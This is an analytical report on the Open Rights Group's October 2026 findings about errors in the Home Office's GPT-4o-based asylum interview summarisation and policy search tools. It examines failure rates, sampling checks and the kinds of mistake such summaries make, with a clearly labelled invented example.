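# Errors in the Home Office's use of ChatGPT models in asylum decisions: the Open Rights Group's findings of October 2026

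## The two AI tools and the report that examined them

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gives its asylum caseworkers two AI tools. The Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, dated 12 October 2026, examines both. Its main finding is that the Home Office's own specialists have failed one tool's output more often since the national rollout than during the pilot. It also reports that nobody checks the quality of the text the other tool generates.

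The Open Rights Group (ORG) is a British digital rights organisation. The first tool, Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS), turns the transcript of an asylum interview into a short summary. The second, Asylum Policy Search (APS), is a chat tool that finds and summarises Home Office information about the countries claimants come from. Both rely on a large language model, an AI system that produces text by predicting likely words. The tools assist a caseworker (usually called a "decision-maker" in Home Office papers), who decides the claim. Ministers call this arrangement "human in the loop". The harm an error can do depends partly on when in a claim the caseworker encounters it.

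### The stages of a claim

A claim begins when a person tells the Home Office that they are seeking asylum. At registration, officials take the person's fingerprints and photograph, ask about their identity, nationality and route to the UK, and briefly record their reasons for the claim, according to *Q&A*, a guide from the University of Oxford's Migration Observatory (Walsh, 2026). Officials can then declare the claim inadmissible, for example because the person passed through a country that the UK considers safe, but most claims go on to a full examination.

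The caseworker next uses APS while preparing for the interview. In its pilot, APS saved about 12 minutes per case at this stage, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). A mistake in an APS answer at this point would reach the caseworker before the claimant has given a full account.

In the substantive interview, which is the main one, the claimant explains what happened to them and why they fear return. It typically lasts several hours and is usually held over a video link, with an interpreter if the claimant needs one. On its page *Claim asylum in the UK*, the government warns claimants to tell the caseworker everything they want considered, because leaving something out can count against them. The caseworker keeps a written record of the interview. The claimant gets a copy at the end, and a copy of the audio recording later.

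An interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office has also begun to introduce technology that transcribes these interviews, according to *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that the Open Rights Group commissioned. The lawyers knew of no public information on how accurate the transcription is, and any errors will be in the text that ACS summarises.

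ACS produces its summary after the interview has been transcribed and before the claim is decided. The decision may come weeks or months after the interview, and a different official may make it. The Home Office describes the purpose of the summary as "(re)familiarisation", which covers both caseworkers who conducted the interview and those who did not. A caseworker who conducted it has some memory to check the summary against, but one who did not may be learning the claimant's story for the first time from the AI's version.

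The caseworker then decides the claim, using what Walsh describes as a two-part test. First, the claimant must have a characteristic that could expose them to persecution, such as their religion or political opinion, and must actually fear it. Second, persecution must be reasonably likely on return, with no protection from the state and no safe place elsewhere in the country. The caseworker considers whether the account is detailed, is consistent with itself and with what the claimant said at screening, and fits the Home Office's country policy notes. These notes (officially Country Policy and Information Notes, or CPINs) describe conditions in a country and how to treat claims from it. The caseworker can use APS again when writing the decision, the stage at which pilot users saved the most time, about 25 minutes per case.

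Some interviews and decisions then go through a quality check, and staff record the results in a system called Calibre. According to *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament by the then minister, Norris (2026), part of the check is whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted in support of the claim. The Home Office wants at least 75% of interviews and of decisions to reach one of two quality scores, QS1 or QS2. *An inspection of asylum casework*, by John Tuckett (2026), the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, found that the main decision-making units had missed that target for over two years. The inspection ran from June to December 2025, before ACS was rolled out, so ACS cannot explain the shortfall. APS was in general use for most of the inspection, but the shortfall began before its rollout too.

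A claimant whom the Home Office refuses can usually appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, where a judge hears the case afresh.

### What goes into each tool and what comes out

ACS takes the transcript and a prompt, a written instruction telling the model how to summarise, and produces what the Home Office calls a "concise summary document". In the pilot, the summary gave no page or paragraph references to the transcript. The designers left them out to keep the tool technically simpler, and the department said it could revisit the choice. Of the 26 caseworkers who answered a survey after the first phase of the pilot, 77% felt the summary helped them to understand the case quickly, but only 42% felt it gave them the right amount of information.

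A caseworker types a question into APS, such as the legal opinion's hypothetical example about the risk of violence against gay men in a given country in a given year. The tool draws on the country policy notes and on the Home Office's responses to individual requests for country information, and returns a written answer. APS seems to have been better supplied with references than ACS. Pilot users reported that it gave sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries. However, the Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a policy paper from January, calls its answers "summaries of summaries", since a policy note already condenses longer reports on a country.

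ORG stresses that both tools generate new text rather than retrieve existing text. The Home Office's statement that ACS will "extract and summarise" information does not distinguish between the two. Suppose a claimant says on one page of the transcript that police detained her in March, and twenty pages later that they detained her again in June. A search function or an index would direct the caseworker to her own words on both pages. A generated summary might say only that police detained her in March, which would be fluent and true but would omit the second detention. A search can also miss a page, but whatever it finds is what the claimant said. To check generated text, the caseworker has to compare it with the transcript, and the pilot version of ACS did not indicate where to look.

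In their opinion for the Open Rights Group, the lawyers accepted that long transcripts are tiring to read and that a tool which lightened the load would probably improve decisions, because a less burdened caseworker is more likely to spot the facts that matter. But they objected to using unsourced prose for this, and asked why the Home Office had not chosen an index, which might list the paragraphs in which a claimant describes torture. They had seen no evidence that the Home Office had considered the alternatives.

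### Which model, and since when

ACS and APS are the Home Office's own tools. They use GPT-4o, one of the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, through Azure AI Foundry, a Microsoft service that gives organisations access to AI models in Microsoft's cloud. ORG's title includes the word "ChatGPT", but the report does not describe caseworkers pasting transcripts into OpenAI's public chatbot.

Sources disagree about which model the tools use. ORG's policy paper of January 2026 named GPT-4. By June, *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing by an ORG campaigner and a colleague at SOAS University of London, named the newer GPT-4o for both tools, as does ORG's October report. Later that month, Bot Mutiny (2026), in *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe*, a summary of a story in the magazine *WIRED*, again named GPT-4, citing documents that ORG had obtained.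 No published government document names the model, according to *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), a post by a writer who went through many of the official papers himself.

Some of this may be loose naming, but the model may also have changed. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the month the first ACS pilot began, so the pilot may have started on the older model. If it did, the error rates from the pilot and the rollout come from slightly different systems.

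The Home Office ran small pilots of both tools between May and December 2024. It rolled out APS to all asylum caseworkers from July 2025. ACS, which it had at one point planned to launch in January 2026, followed in April. On 20 April, in a separate ministerial answer also titled *Asylum*, Norris (2026) listed ACS as one of two tools "in use in asylum casework currently", but also stated that the department had not yet rolled it out operationally. Eight days later, Norris said that ACS had become operational on 27 April. If so, the period from April to July 2026, which ORG uses to estimate how few summaries the Home Office has checked, includes little more than three months of live use.

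The evidence suggests that every caseworker has access to the tools, but it does not establish ORG's claim that the Home Office is using them "in every asylum decision". Caseworkers may not use them in some cases, and the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries ACS has produced.

### How ORG investigated

ORG investigated for six months, mostly by asking questions. Two members of Parliament, Bell Ribeiro-Addy of the governing Labour Party and Carla Denyer of the Green Party, helped. Between March and August 2026 they tabled eleven written questions, to which a minister must reply on the record, and sent two letters. Alex Norris, then the minister responsible for asylum, replied by letter on 22 June, and his successor, Anna Turley, did the same on 7 August.

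The remaining material came through freedom of information (FOI) requests, which anyone can make to a public body and which the body may refuse on grounds such as cost. ORG lists six FOI responses among its sources. Illingworth counts ten requests, of which the Home Office refused five on cost grounds. That leaves five requests, one fewer than ORG's six responses, possibly because ORG counted a refusal as a response.

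According to the Open Rights Group, the Home Office refused to give key information about staff training, the prompts, and how it tests the tools for quality. It released its data protection impact assessments, which set out the risks of handling personal data, only with passages blacked out. Illingworth says the equality assessments and the marking form that the specialists use are also unpublished. The Home Office gave reasons for some refusals. It withheld the ACS prompt on grounds of cyber security and possible abuse of the system, which the group's lawyers found hard to understand, and it said the data used to train the model belonged to the companies that built it.

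In June 2026 the Information Commissioner, who rules on disputes about FOI requests, upheld one of the Home Office's refusals. The requester had asked for information about the evaluation of the asylum AI pilots. The ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) found that the department could lawfully withhold it because it concerned the formulation of government policy and because some or all of it had been supplied in confidence. The ruling did not decide whether the evaluation was any good.

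ORG campaigns to ban AI from immigration decisions and wants the Home Office to suspend both tools. That is a reason to treat its wording with caution (the subtitle includes "incompetence"), but its error figures come from the Home Office's published pilot evaluation and its replies. The department has little reason to overstate how often its own tool fails. ORG's reading of the figures is more open to argument, particularly where the replies contradict one another. It reports conflicting official accounts of caseworkers' training, the tools' maturity and how the Home Office tested them.

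The report also covers the speed of decisions. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, an account of the full 20-page report, the average monthly number of initial asylum decisions since April 2026 has been about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision has grown by 29%. These figures seem at odds with ministers' claims of efficiency, but they cannot show that the tools slowed decisions, since the number of decisions also depends on factors such as staffing and the mix of cases.

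Press coverage began on 13 October. ORG campaigner Sara Alsherif told *WIRED* that by the end of the month the borders inspector had asked ORG for more information while choosing topics for next year's inspections. The inspector's office would not confirm which topics it was considering. A Home Office spokesperson replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information. The spokesperson added that the department had committed to publishing updated evaluations of the rollout.

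ORG had no access to the tools, and its evidence does not include a real interview transcript alongside the ACS summary of it. No faulty summary from an actual claim has become public. The evidence about errors in ACS consists of counts by Home Office staff, who could see both documents, and the rules those staff used to decide what was a failure.

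## How many interview summaries failed the Home Office's own checks

Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 ACS summaries from live use and failed 45 of them, or 22%, at first review. In the 2024 pilot, specialists rejected 9%. The two figures come from different tests, and neither is the share of summaries that contained a mistake.

### How the specialists mark a summary

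These specialists, whom the Home Office calls subject matter experts, mark each summary against an unpublished form. Illingworth quotes a September 2026 reply to a freedom of information request in which the department explained the pass rule. A summary fails if the specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid", meaning that it would not help a caseworker see what the claim is about. It also fails if it scores 2 or below for consistency, which concerns whether its facts are right.

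The form has five criteria, and a low score on any of the other three cannot make a summary fail. One of these is relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. A summary that mentions a claimant's detention in March but not her second one in June contains nothing false, so it could score well for consistency. A specialist who noticed the gap could mark it down for relevance, but it would still pass unless the specialist also thought the gap made it useless for orientation. A glaring omission might well do that, but a summary can tell a caseworker what kind of claim they have and still lack a detail that would determine the decision.

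The rule is easier to defend if the caseworker also reads the whole transcript. Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and one who does so will find the June detention there. If a caseworker relies on the summary instead, the missing detention may matter more than any error that would make the summary fail the check.

The failure rate therefore does not show how many summaries contained errors. Some summaries with mistakes will pass, because a consistency score of 3 is enough and a summary can contain errors and still score 3. Others may fail because they are too vague or muddled to be useful, even if they contain no false statements. Without a breakdown of the 45 failures by criterion, it is impossible to say how many contained a factual error.

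### The results from April to July 2026

Of the 203 summaries, 139 passed the first review and 45 failed. The other 19 have no stated result. The Home Office sends a summary to a second review if it fails or if a specialist flags it, so the most likely explanation is that a specialist flagged these 19 without passing or failing them. But then 64 summaries would have gone to the second review, and its results cover only 56. The other eight may still have been waiting for review when the Home Office replied, or the explanation may be wrong.

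At the second review, 30 of the 56 summaries failed. Illingworth writes that these 30 "failed again", but some may have failed for the first time, because only 45 summaries failed the first review and so at least 11 of the 56 had not failed before.

The results give three percentages that measure different things. The 95% intervals in the table, calculated for this report by the Wilson method, show the range of underlying rates reasonably consistent with each result if the summaries were a random sample.

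| Result | Share | What it measures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 203 | 22% | Sampled summaries that failed the first review | 17 to 28% |
| 30 of 56 | 54% | Summaries at second review that failed there | 41 to 66% |
| 30 of 203 | 15% | Sampled summaries that failed the second review | 11 to 20% |

The 54% figure is a poor guide to ACS summaries in general, because it is based on 56 that the specialists had already picked out as faulty or doubtful. Adding the 22% and the 15% would probably count many summaries twice.

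If the second review exists to correct the first, 15% is the better estimate of how many summaries fail the Home Office's test, but it may still be too low. If all 45 summaries that failed the first review went to the second, the second reviewers overturned at least 15 of those failures, a third. Specialists evidently disagree quite often about the same summary, so some of the 139 passes may have deserved to fail, but summaries that passed without a flag were not reviewed again.

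In a passage of its full report quoted by the Electronic Immigration Network, the Open Rights Group describes 22% and 15% of the sampled summaries at the two stages as "not fit for use". It also notes that the exact procedure for failing a summary was unclear. "Not fit for use" is a fair paraphrase, and fairer than "inaccurate", because the test partly assessed usefulness.

The Home Office has not publicly explained how it chose the 203 summaries, which is a bigger source of uncertainty. ORG calls the exercise "dip sampling", which means checking a small selection of items, not necessarily chosen at random. The 22% figure would be too high if the specialists started with summaries that caseworkers had complained about, and too low if they mostly chose summaries of short interviews or simple claims. The intervals account only for chance variation and cannot correct for either kind of selection.

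### The pilot of 2024

The Home Office tested ACS in two of its decision-making units, which it chose because they were available, not because they were typical. The test ran in two phases of eight weeks each. In May and June 2024, 60 caseworkers used the tool and 15 formed a comparison group. In September and October, the same units provided a test group of 45 and another comparison group of 15. Over both phases, the test groups logged 334 cases and the comparison groups logged 95.

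Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it. They judged 9% inaccurate or incomplete and removed them from the pilot, and caseworkers handled those claims in the usual way. The Home Office evaluation does not state how many summaries the specialists checked, but if the number was close to the 334 logged cases, they rejected about 30. The evaluation also does not give separate figures for the two phases, which might have shown whether the tool was improving.

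A second figure from the pilot often appears alongside the 9%. Of the people who used summaries that passed the checks, 23% were not fully confident in the information. This figure measures opinion. After the first phase, 26 of the 60 caseworkers in the test group answered a survey. After the second, only six of 45 did, and the evaluators left those answers out. If the 23% comes from the first survey, as seems likely, it represents six caseworkers. The evaluators also warn that people who choose to respond may differ from those who do not.

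The six were also judging summaries that specialists had already approved. Their doubts could mean that the specialists had missed some errors, or could reflect how hard it was to check summaries without references to the transcript.

Ministers have nonetheless used the 23% as if it measured accuracy. In a parliamentary question in April 2026, Norris was asked what assessment the Home Office had made of the error rates of its asylum AI tools. Under the heading "Error Rates", he gave the 9% and the 23%, both from a pilot that had ended 18 months earlier, but no error rate for APS.

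### The claim that half the testers reported wrong information

The evaluation does not contain the much worse result that some press coverage attributed to the pilot, namely that half of the caseworkers who tested ACS said it gave them incorrect information.

In the evaluation, 42% of survey respondents (11 people) felt the summary gave them the right *amount* of information. *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system*, a story from Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news service, later reported that less than half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it gave them the *correct* information. Context did not give the percentage, but no other result in the evaluation fits that description.

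About a week later, *Why the Home Office's 'AI Asylum Success Story' Was Anything But*, an article in Byline Times by the campaigning non-profit Foxglove, said that half of the caseworkers had reported *incorrect* information. It cited Context, which had not made that stronger claim. A caseworker who does not call the information correct has not necessarily called it incorrect, and in any case the survey result was about the amount of information.

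The other 15 respondents may have found the summaries too short or too long, or had no view. Some may have meant that important facts were missing, which would be a real fault, but the published result does not separate them from those who wanted shorter summaries. The same Foxglove article correctly quotes the 9%, which is still the pilot's only published measure of faulty summaries.

### Whether the failure rate has risen since the pilot

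Error rates from the live sampling "are higher than the pilot testing", as ORG says, and chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If the pilot produced about 334 summaries, the 95% interval around its 9% error rate runs from roughly 6 to 13%. The interval for the first live review starts at 17%, well above that. The evidence of a real increase is weaker for the second review, whose interval starts at 11% and overlaps with the pilot's.

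The harder problem is that the two groups of specialists applied different tests. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. Under the live rule, it counts mainly against a summary's relevance, and a summary cannot fail on relevance. The pilot's specialists might therefore have rejected some of the 139 summaries that passed in 2026, in which case ORG's comparison understates the rise. But a summary can fail the live rule on usefulness, which is not among the pilot's stated grounds for removal. A summary that was accurate and complete but badly organised could therefore have survived in 2024 and failed in 2026, which would make the comparison overstate the rise. The sizes of these two effects are unknown, so it is unclear whether the comparison overstates or understates the rise overall.

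The pilot also covered two units, while ACS is now available across the country and is probably used on a wider range of claims. The people marking the summaries may have had different expertise, since the Home Office calls them "technical specialists" in one case and "subject matter experts" in the other. The underlying model may also have changed. The instructions given to the pilot's specialists might clear up some of this, but the evaluation does not include them, and the ICO has allowed the Home Office to withhold further information about it. A more direct test would be for today's specialists to mark a batch of the 2024 summaries on the current form.

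ORG's figures show that specialists now fail a larger share of the summaries they check, but not that ACS has become less accurate. The Home Office also has little basis for saying that it has become more accurate. The pilot evaluation recommended that the department address the tool's limitations before a full rollout and then monitor it continuously to make sure its accuracy did not change. The sampling is the only such monitoring of ACS with published results, and those results do not show that its accuracy has stayed the same.

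The change in how summaries are checked is clearer than any change in how often they fail. In the pilot, specialists checked every summary first, so the 9% they rejected never reached a caseworker. Since April 2026 they have checked only a selection, and caseworkers use the rest without a specialist having read them. If the 203 are typical, between 15 and 22 of every 100 summaries that caseworkers open would fail the Home Office's test. Even at the pilot's 9% failure rate, caseworkers would now be receiving faulty summaries that specialists would previously have caught.

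The pilot evaluation found that ACS saved time and had no apparent effect on the quality of decisions. But the caseworkers were using summaries that specialists had already screened, which limits how far these results apply to the live tool.

### How small a share the specialists check

ORG says specialists checked "just 0.3% of total generated summaries" between April and July. This figure is based on an average of 17,515 asylum cases a month, or 70,060 over the four months. The 203 summaries checked are 0.29% of that total, or about one in 345. Illingworth does the same calculation and points out that the Home Office could replace the estimate with an actual figure.

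However, 70,060 is an estimate of the number of cases, not summaries. A case has a summary only if the claimant has had a substantive interview and someone has run the transcript through ACS. Each case without a summary lowers the true number of summaries and raises the share that was checked.

The four-month period is also too long, since ACS was probably in live use for only a little over three of those months. At the same monthly average, that gives about 55,000 cases and a share of just under 0.4%. The monthly average may also be too high for this period, since ORG reported a 42% fall in initial decisions. Reducing the case figure by 42% would leave about 32,000 cases and raise the share to roughly 0.6%.

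Both adjustments are rough. The number of summaries would be the best basis for the estimate, but it is undisclosed. The number of substantive interviews would be better than the number of cases, since ACS summarises interviews, and the number of decisions would at least exclude claims that were far from a decision.

If 203 were 1% of the total, ACS would have produced 20,300 summaries, and if it were 5%, only 4,060. A total of 4,060 would be low for a tool that every asylum caseworker in the country could use for three months, unless many of them ignored it. The evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as ORG's 0.3%, but the specialists very probably left the great majority of summaries unchecked.

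Checking only a small share of the summaries does not make the 22% unreliable, because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size and hardly at all on its share of the total. A random sample of 203 summaries would give almost as precise an estimate for 70,000 summaries as for 7,000. The small share does matter to individual claimants, because a specialist will almost certainly never see their summaries.

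### What ORG means by "no quality assurance"

In the same list of findings, ORG states that there is "no quality assurance" for ACS summaries and that Home Office specialists checked some of them. Taken literally, these statements conflict, because marking summaries against a form is a kind of quality assurance.

They are easier to reconcile if "quality assurance" means the routine checks on asylum work whose results go into Calibre. In those checks, assessors look at whether the caseworker considered all the supporting documents, which they can do without comparing the ACS summary with the transcript. According to Illingworth, the checks do not cover the summary at all, and Turley confirmed this in August 2026.

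Before the rollout, Norris had also referred to "existing quality control processes", and said that Home Office analysts planned further evaluations of ACS. But those processes were designed to check work by people. A check on a caseworker's decision might catch the effects of a bad summary if the caseworker had relied on it and the assessor went back to the transcript, but it would miss a bad summary that had not visibly affected the decision.

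ORG's statement is therefore too broad. The Home Office monitors the quality of ACS summaries by checking a sample, but it does not routinely check the summary in each claim. Sampling can reveal that the tool needs fixing, but it gives much less protection to the person whose interview the tool has summarised, because a caseworker may already have used the summary by the time a specialist fails it.

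## What kinds of mistake the summaries contain

Nobody has published an example of a faulty ACS summary, and the official descriptions of the faults are only a few words long. The Home Office evaluation states that the 9% of summaries removed from the pilot were "inaccurate or had missing information", but does not say how many had each fault. In the 2026 checks, a summary failed if it had low factual consistency or was no use for orientation. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the *WIRED* story, ORG found that specialists often judged summaries unfit for use because of factual errors or misrepresentations. That suggests many of the failures concerned accuracy as well as usefulness, though "often" does not establish how many.

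It is also unclear how serious the errors were, because the evaluation does not grade them. One rejected summary may have had the wrong date for a journey, and another may have left out the whole reason for the claim. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*, a trade-press account of a story in *The i Paper*, refers to "serious errors" in the pilot. The lawyers who advised the Open Rights Group wrote that it was "entirely unknown" whether the model had invented material or simply summarised badly.

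The way language models work, and tests of them in other fields, give some idea of which mistakes to expect.

### Four kinds of mistake

A language model writes a summary one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates which tokens are likely to come next, given the transcript, the prompt and the summary so far, and selects one. Training makes accurate wording more likely, but this process does not include checking finished sentences against the transcript. Developers can add that check as a separate step.

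A **false statement** has no basis in the transcript. Developers often call this "hallucination". It can happen when documents of a certain type usually include a certain detail, which makes the model likely to write it even if nobody mentioned it. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026), a paper on language models in policing, gives the example of an AI-written witness statement that described a woman as having "average height and brown hair", although the interview contained no description of her. Witness statements often describe people, which is probably why the model added a description.

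An **omission** is harder to define, because every summary leaves things out. The Open Rights Group says that summarising an asylum case "necessarily requires omission, simplification, and selection". An omission is a mistake when the missing fact matters to the claim. A model cannot reliably identify those facts, although the prompt may give it some guidance. It is more likely to leave out a fact that the claimant mentions once, briefly, than one that comes up repeatedly. GPT-4o can process about 128,000 tokens at once, several times the length of a 50-page transcript. But length still adds to the risk, because language models tend to use material in the middle of a long document less reliably than material at either end.

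A **distortion** changes the meaning of something the claimant did say. The summary might merge two events, turn "I think" into a plain fact, or attribute one person's words to another. Compression makes this more likely, because to fit three sentences into one, the model has to drop qualifications and identify who "he" and "they" refer to, which it can get wrong. What *WIRED* calls "misrepresentations" are probably distortions.

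A summary can also be **too vague to use**. Phrases such as "problems with the authorities" fit almost any asylum claim, so they are rarely false and a model can easily produce them. Instructing the model to be brief may make such phrases more common.

One sentence can contain more than one kind of mistake. For example, a summary that merges two detentions distorts the first and omits the second. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a study of AI-generated answers to questions about academic papers, labelled answers as both incomplete and incorrect when both applied. Any breakdown of the ACS failures would need a similar rule, or the totals would depend on which mistake the specialist noticed first.

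### An invented example

The transcript and summary below are invented, and ACS did not produce the summary. The transcript contains ten lines of a claimant's answers as an interpreter might give them in English, without the caseworker's questions.

1. I left my country in August 2024. My cousin paid for the journey.
2. The police took me in March, after the meeting of the teachers' union. They kept me two nights.
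3. They wanted the names of the others. I gave no names.
4. My father signed a paper and they let me go.
5. Before this, my uncle came to our house. He said if I went on with the union he would kill me himself.
6. I think he came in January. It was cold. Perhaps it was February.
7. No, my uncle is not in the police. He has a friend there.
8. After my grandmother's funeral they took me again. That was June.
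9. The second time was eleven days. They beat my feet. I still cannot walk far.
10. My mother says men have come to the house twice to ask for me. She does not know who they are.

A faulty summary might read:

> The claimant was active in a teachers' union. In January 2024 her uncle, a police officer, threatened to kill her because of this. In March 2024 police detained her for two nights and charged her with unlawful assembly. She left the country in August 2024, and her family has had difficulties since.

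| Kind of mistake | In the summary | In the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Police charged her with unlawful assembly | She mentions no charge |
| Omission | Nothing about June | Police detained her again, for eleven days, and beat her feet (lines 8 and 9) |
| Distortion of certainty | The threat came in January | She thinks January, perhaps February (line 6) |
| Distortion of a person's role | Her uncle is a police officer | He has a friend in the police (line 7) |
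| Vagueness | Her family "has had difficulties" | Unknown men have come twice to ask for her (line 10) |

Someone who had not read the transcript would see nothing odd in the summary. It gives events in chronological order, unlike the interview, and the invented charge makes the arrest easier to understand.

Checking each statement in the summary against the transcript would reveal the errors about the charge and the uncle's job, and the date stated with too much certainty. It would miss the omitted detention, because no sentence in the summary refers to June. To find that omission, the checker would have to go through the 50-page transcript and check whether each important fact appears in the summary, which takes much longer.

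A smaller problem is that the claimant gives a year only for her departure, so "March 2024" is an inference, though probably a correct one. One specialist might mark it as unsupported while another might not notice it. Such differences could explain some of the disagreement between the Home Office's first and second reviews.

A summary could also avoid false statements by leaving out almost all the detail. For example, "The claimant fears return because of problems with the authorities and a relative" is true, but a caseworker could not tell from it which claim they had opened.

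### What asylum interviews add

An account has usually been interpreted and transcribed before ACS receives it, and each step can introduce ambiguity. Persian uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so an interpreter has to work out who is meant. Arabic has different words for a father's brother and a mother's brother, but both become "uncle" in English. Dates may also need converting, since the Ethiopian calendar runs seven or eight years behind the one used in Britain. If the interpreter converts only some of the dates, the transcript will contain contradictions that the claimant never made. A summary may then repeat a contradiction or hide it by choosing one of the dates.

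The Open Rights Group argues that a model trained largely on English-language material poses extra risks when it summarises interviews with people whose first language is not English. The transcript is in English, which should reduce the problem, but interpreted English can be unusual and contains names, places and insults that seldom appear in the training data. The group also notes that nobody outside the Home Office knows how the pilot's errors varied by nationality, language or complexity of the case. The failure rate for one group of claimants could be much higher than the overall rate of 22%.

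Insults need particular care because they can be evidence of why someone was attacked. In an essay of August 2025, Roshan Melwani, who has worked at a human rights law firm, described a Somali refugee whom militiamen had called "langaap", a slur that roughly means "minority". A summary that recorded only that the men insulted him would lose the link between the violence and his minority status. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* warns of a similar fault in policing, where translation tools may replace or rephrase offensive language in a victim's statement.

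Melwani also worries about smaller changes of wording, such as "left" for "fled", "stayed" for "hid", or "imprisoned" for "enslaved". These are the essay's illustrations, not changes found in ACS summaries. A specialist could easily accept such changes as paraphrases. For example, "She left the village" is true of someone who fled it, but it doesn't convey that she was afraid.

The order in which claimants tell their story can also cause errors. Survivors of torture and persecution often struggle to tell their story in sequence, as Melwani notes, and may talk around the worst events before describing them. In the invented interview, the claimant describes the threat after the first detention, although the threat happened earlier. To put events in order, a model also has to distinguish whether "they took me again" introduces a new event or returns to an old one. In a long interview, the two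 descriptions may be many pages apart and differ in detail. The model may merge two detentions into one, which leaves a detention out of the summary, or treat one detention as two, which makes the claimant appear to allege something she did not.

Some facts never reach the transcript. In case files, Tuckett's inspectors found caseworkers asking claimants to limit their answers and failing to explore important facts. More than 80% of decision-makers surveyed by the inspectorate felt that interviews, then nominally two hours long, were too short. The Home Office replied that since November 2024 it had allowed at least two and a half hours, and up to three where necessary. Even a perfect summary of a rushed interview would lack whatever the claimant had no chance to say, and specialists who compared it with the transcript would rightly pass it.

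*Responsible AI in criminal justice* cautions against using a language model to correct the wording of a software-generated interview transcript or to work out who is speaking. Without additional training for the task, the model can introduce more errors than it removes. There is no public evidence that the Home Office uses language models in this way.

### Evidence from other fields

The research that comes closest to an asylum interview is a 2024 pilot study by So and colleagues, which Melwani cites. It used psychiatric interviews with people who had fled North Korea. The researchers trained a GPT model further on examples labelled by experts, then tested how well it identified symptoms of trauma. The model identified symptoms well, scoring 0.82 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of symptoms found with the share of findings that were correct, but it did poorly at matching them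 to the relevant parts of the transcript. Melwani argues that the task is harder for ACS because it involves many cultures and interpreted speech. The comparison is loose, since identifying symptoms is a different task from writing a summary.

Legal texts provide clearer examples of errors in summaries. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), which tests language models on risks in Korean judicial work, gave models candidate summaries of court rulings. In one case, the Supreme Court had rejected the lower court's reasoning and held a mortgage contract void because a party lacked the capacity to make decisions. The model A.X 3.1 Light accepted a summary in which the Supreme Court agreed with the lower court. The summary also reduced the question of capacity to something like a fixed IQ threshold. These errors were plausible because they used ideas that come up in disputes about capacity.

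Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted a summary that gave the same ruling's conclusion correctly but left out the evidence for it and the court's answer to the lower court. The researchers considered this failure especially relevant to real use, because a reader without the original has little sign that anything is missing. Both models are much smaller than the leading ones, and they were judging summaries instead of writing them. The results are therefore better evidence of the danger of using one model to check another than of how often GPT-4o would make such mistakes.

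Automatic checks can also miss omissions because their instructions exclude them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines a language model that developers use to check AI-written clinical notes against transcripts. The model's original instructions said that information in the transcript but missing from the note was not an error, and told the model not to flag it. The paper compares these instructions with two alternatives, one that deletes the exclusion and one that also tells the model to look for clinically significant omissions. Under the original instructions, a note could leave out a patient's allergy and still pass. The Home Office's pass rule for ACS summaries has a milder version of the same weakness because it treats relevance leniently.

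Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, describes another form of the problem in a British government tool at the Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides whom to bar from working with children or vulnerable adults. The tool summarises the evidence about a person and, unlike the pilot version of ACS, cites the source document for each point. Automated checks then test whether the statements follow from the passages the tool retrieved. Illingworth points out that a summary could miss a whole page of evidence and still pass, with every citation working correctly. References and automated checks would help against false statements in ACS summaries, but on their own they would do little about omissions.

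None of this provides an error rate that could replace the missing breakdown of ACS failures. Rates from other fields are also hard to compare with the Home Office's, because researchers often count errors per sentence while the Home Office counts failed summaries. If each sentence in a 30-sentence summary had an independent 1% chance of containing a false statement, about 26% of summaries would contain at least one. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult transcripts, which would lower that figure, but many summaries could still contain a mistake. The calculation does not cover omissions, because they do not appear in any sentence.

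A test designed for asylum interviews would need to vary the features that seem likely to cause mistakes. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) offers a possible design. The study used a language model to generate 150 interview transcripts that differed in theme, length, complexity of language, style of communication and how directly the speaker answered the questions, then compared how language models and human experts labelled the themes. The Home Office could use a similar set to find out whether ACS does worse on long or rambling interviews, without using any claimant's data. However, generated transcripts are probably tidier than real ones, so good results would not prove that ACS is reliable on real interviews.

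### Repeated runs and newer models

Language models usually choose among likely tokens partly at random, so the same transcript and prompt can produce different summaries. The Home Office has said that ACS "does not learn and change based on user interaction", but that does not rule out this kind of variation. A caseworker who reads one summary cannot tell whether a second attempt would have included the June detention.

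In his October post, Illingworth set out to rebuild the unpublished prompt, sit the interview himself, and run it a hundred times to show how the output changed. Repetition can reveal faults that a single trial would probably miss. If a model left out a particular fact in one summary out of 20, a hundred runs would almost certainly show the omission at least once. But a fault that occurred once in a hundred runs on average would have about a 37% chance of never appearing.

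Such a test gives only an indication of how ACS behaves. The prompt is a reconstruction, and a small difference in wording can change what a model includes. The Home Office may also use different settings or process the transcript first. One interview cannot represent claims from dozens of countries, and someone playing a claimant is unlikely to reproduce the effects of trauma. Consistent summaries can also be inaccurate, since a hundred of them could all omit the same detention.

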